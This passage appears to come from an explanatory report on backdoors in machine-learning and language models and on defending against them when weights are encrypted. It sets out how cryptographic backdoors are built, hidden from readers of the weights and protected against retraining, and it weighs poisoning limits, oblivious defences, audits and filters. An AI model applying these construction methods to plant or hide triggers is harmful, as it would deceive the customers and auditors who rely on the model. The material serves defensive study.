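Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add such a backdoor to the result of any training procedure. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No efficient tester who can only query the backdoored model can distinguish it from the honestly trained one, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

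Someone who can read the weights still can't find a triggered input without the signing key, but they may notice that the network contains a signature check. Encrypting the weights prevents this. A bank that runs a vendor's encrypted credit model can only query it, which is the situation the proof covers. The encryption that protects an honest vendor's weights therefore also helps a dishonest vendor hide the signature check.

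Further training may not remove the backdoor. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so small changes to its weights don't affect the answer, and training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect any network from being changed by further training. The attacker combines three copies of the network by majority vote. Changing one weight can alter at most one vote, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing.

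### Backdoors that readable weights do not reveal

Their other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights. It works for a network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input x by a random list g, adds a random number b, and computes cos(2π(g · x + b)).

The attacker picks a secret change to the input, say k = (1, 1), and chooses lists whose dot product with k is a whole number plus one half. The lists (0.2, 0.3) and (1.9, −0.4) qualify because their entries sum to 0.5 and 1.5. Adding k to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn, ignoring full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The final decision is a weighted sum of the cosines, so it flips too.

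Real lists are much longer, and the products are only approximately a whole number plus one half. Telling these lists from truly random ones would mean solving a continuous version of learning with errors, the problem that also protects homomorphically encrypted weights. But the attacker risks exposing k, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get it.

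The attacker needs to control only the random numbers. Even a proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not reveal the backdoor, unless the customer supplied the random numbers or the company also proved that it drew them honestly.

Later work extends these results to ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds a hidden pattern to a network's weights. Its proof relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in random data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its backdoors worked in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the network. But accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a blood-cell classifier that kept its 98% accuracy while the trigger worked 96%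 of the time. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) hides the signature check itself, using obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable but leaves it working.

These attackers change the weights or the random numbers directly. Someone who can only poison the training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the examples' labels. If training can teach a model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails to install the backdoor. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

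The defender still needs examples of triggered inputs, which can come from earlier incidents or from programs that search for triggers. These programs usually need the model's weights, so encryption also makes poisoned backdoors harder to find, although it doesn't give them the mathematical protection that the signature backdoor has.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes avoid a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) run the model on random inputs and combine its outputs, never submitting the suspicious input itself.

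Suppose the correct score is 2 times the first number plus 3 times the second, and the supplied model scores most applications correctly but contains a backdoor for (3, 1). To score (3, 1), the lender picks a random application, say (2, 1), and adds it to the real one to get (5, 2). The model scores these at 7 and 16, and the difference, 9, is the correct score for (3, 1). The attacker can't prepare for these queries because the lender chose them at random. The lender repeats this with other random applications and combines the results so a few wrong answers don't matter.

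The method only needs to query the model, so it also works when the model is encrypted. A host could add the inputs and subtract the scores while they are encrypted. The lender has to choose random applications that resemble real ones, because a test of the model's accuracy covers only realistic applications. Every decision also requires several predictions, which take a lot of computation under homomorphic encryption.

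The main limitation is that the 2024 paper's proof covers only tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. Diagnosing a tumour from a scan or continuing a text is unlikely to be that simple. For the tasks it does cover, the proof assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor.

Randomised smoothing offers no such guarantee. It runs the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker can make the outputs wrong throughout that neighbourhood. According to the 2022 paper, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can also design the signature backdoor to withstand it.

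### What encryption prevents defenders from checking

Most other defences require someone to read the training data, the weights or the inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes several common ones, and the table lists these along with two further checks.

| Defence | What the defender must read | Who can do it after encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove training examples that look unusual inside the network | Training data and the network's internal values | The model owner, using its own unencrypted copies |
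| Search for an input change that acts as a trigger | Weights | The model owner, using its own copy |
| Remove neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then retrain | Weights | The model owner, before encrypting the result |
| Alter an input heavily and see whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | Inputs and answers | The user, or a program inside trusted hardware |
| Refuse suspicious inputs | Inputs | The user, or a program inside trusted hardware |
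| Block dangerous actions | Decrypted answers | Whoever carries out the action |

Encryption hinders outsiders who want to check a model for backdoors much more than it hinders the owner, who can inspect the model before encrypting it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored language models for testing detection methods, assumes that the defender has the weights but not the training data. A bank with an encrypted model has neither the weights nor the training data.

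The owner could prove certain facts about the hidden weights, such as limits on their size or on how many are nonzero. But *ServeGuard* (2026) warns that a carefully built hidden payload can satisfy all such limits. Letting an independent auditor examine the readable model before it is encrypted would probably be more useful. The owner could then publish a commitment to those weights, so that customers can check that the encrypted model uses the same ones. The auditor could still miss a backdoor, because readable weights do not reveal every kind.

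Owners can also keep poisoned documents out of the training data by preferring sources they know and recording where each document came from. Hu and colleagues recommend this but do not expect filtering alone to be enough, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the ones in their study read like ordinary technical notes. An owner who adapts a public model also inherits the effects of any poisoned data its original developer let through. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes extra training that neutralises a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown, and the owner could do this before encryption.

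Input filters conflict with secrecy more directly, because they have to read the input. Having users screen their own inputs doesn't stop a malicious user, who can skip the check. Like the detectors for model copying, filters are useless to a host that receives only ciphertexts, but they can run inside trusted hardware. Attestation can also cover the filter's code, so users can find out what it looks for. The owner still has to decide what the filter may report, because a log of blocked prompts would reveal what users wrote.

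Even when inputs are readable, a filter can't be expected to stop every carefully built attack, though it may still stop ordinary ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering both prompts and answers can be computationally infeasible. In the loan example, a filter that doesn't know the attacker's public key can't tell a request carrying a four-cent signature from an honest one. Rounding every loan to whole dollars would destroy the signature even if the filter couldn't recognise it, but a careful attacker would hide it in digits the lender needs.

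Hu and colleagues consider it more practical for agents to have their commands checked before they run. The user's computer can confine the agent to a restricted area, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to approve risky ones. These checks work the same way whether or not the weights are encrypted, because a command must be readable before a computer can run it.
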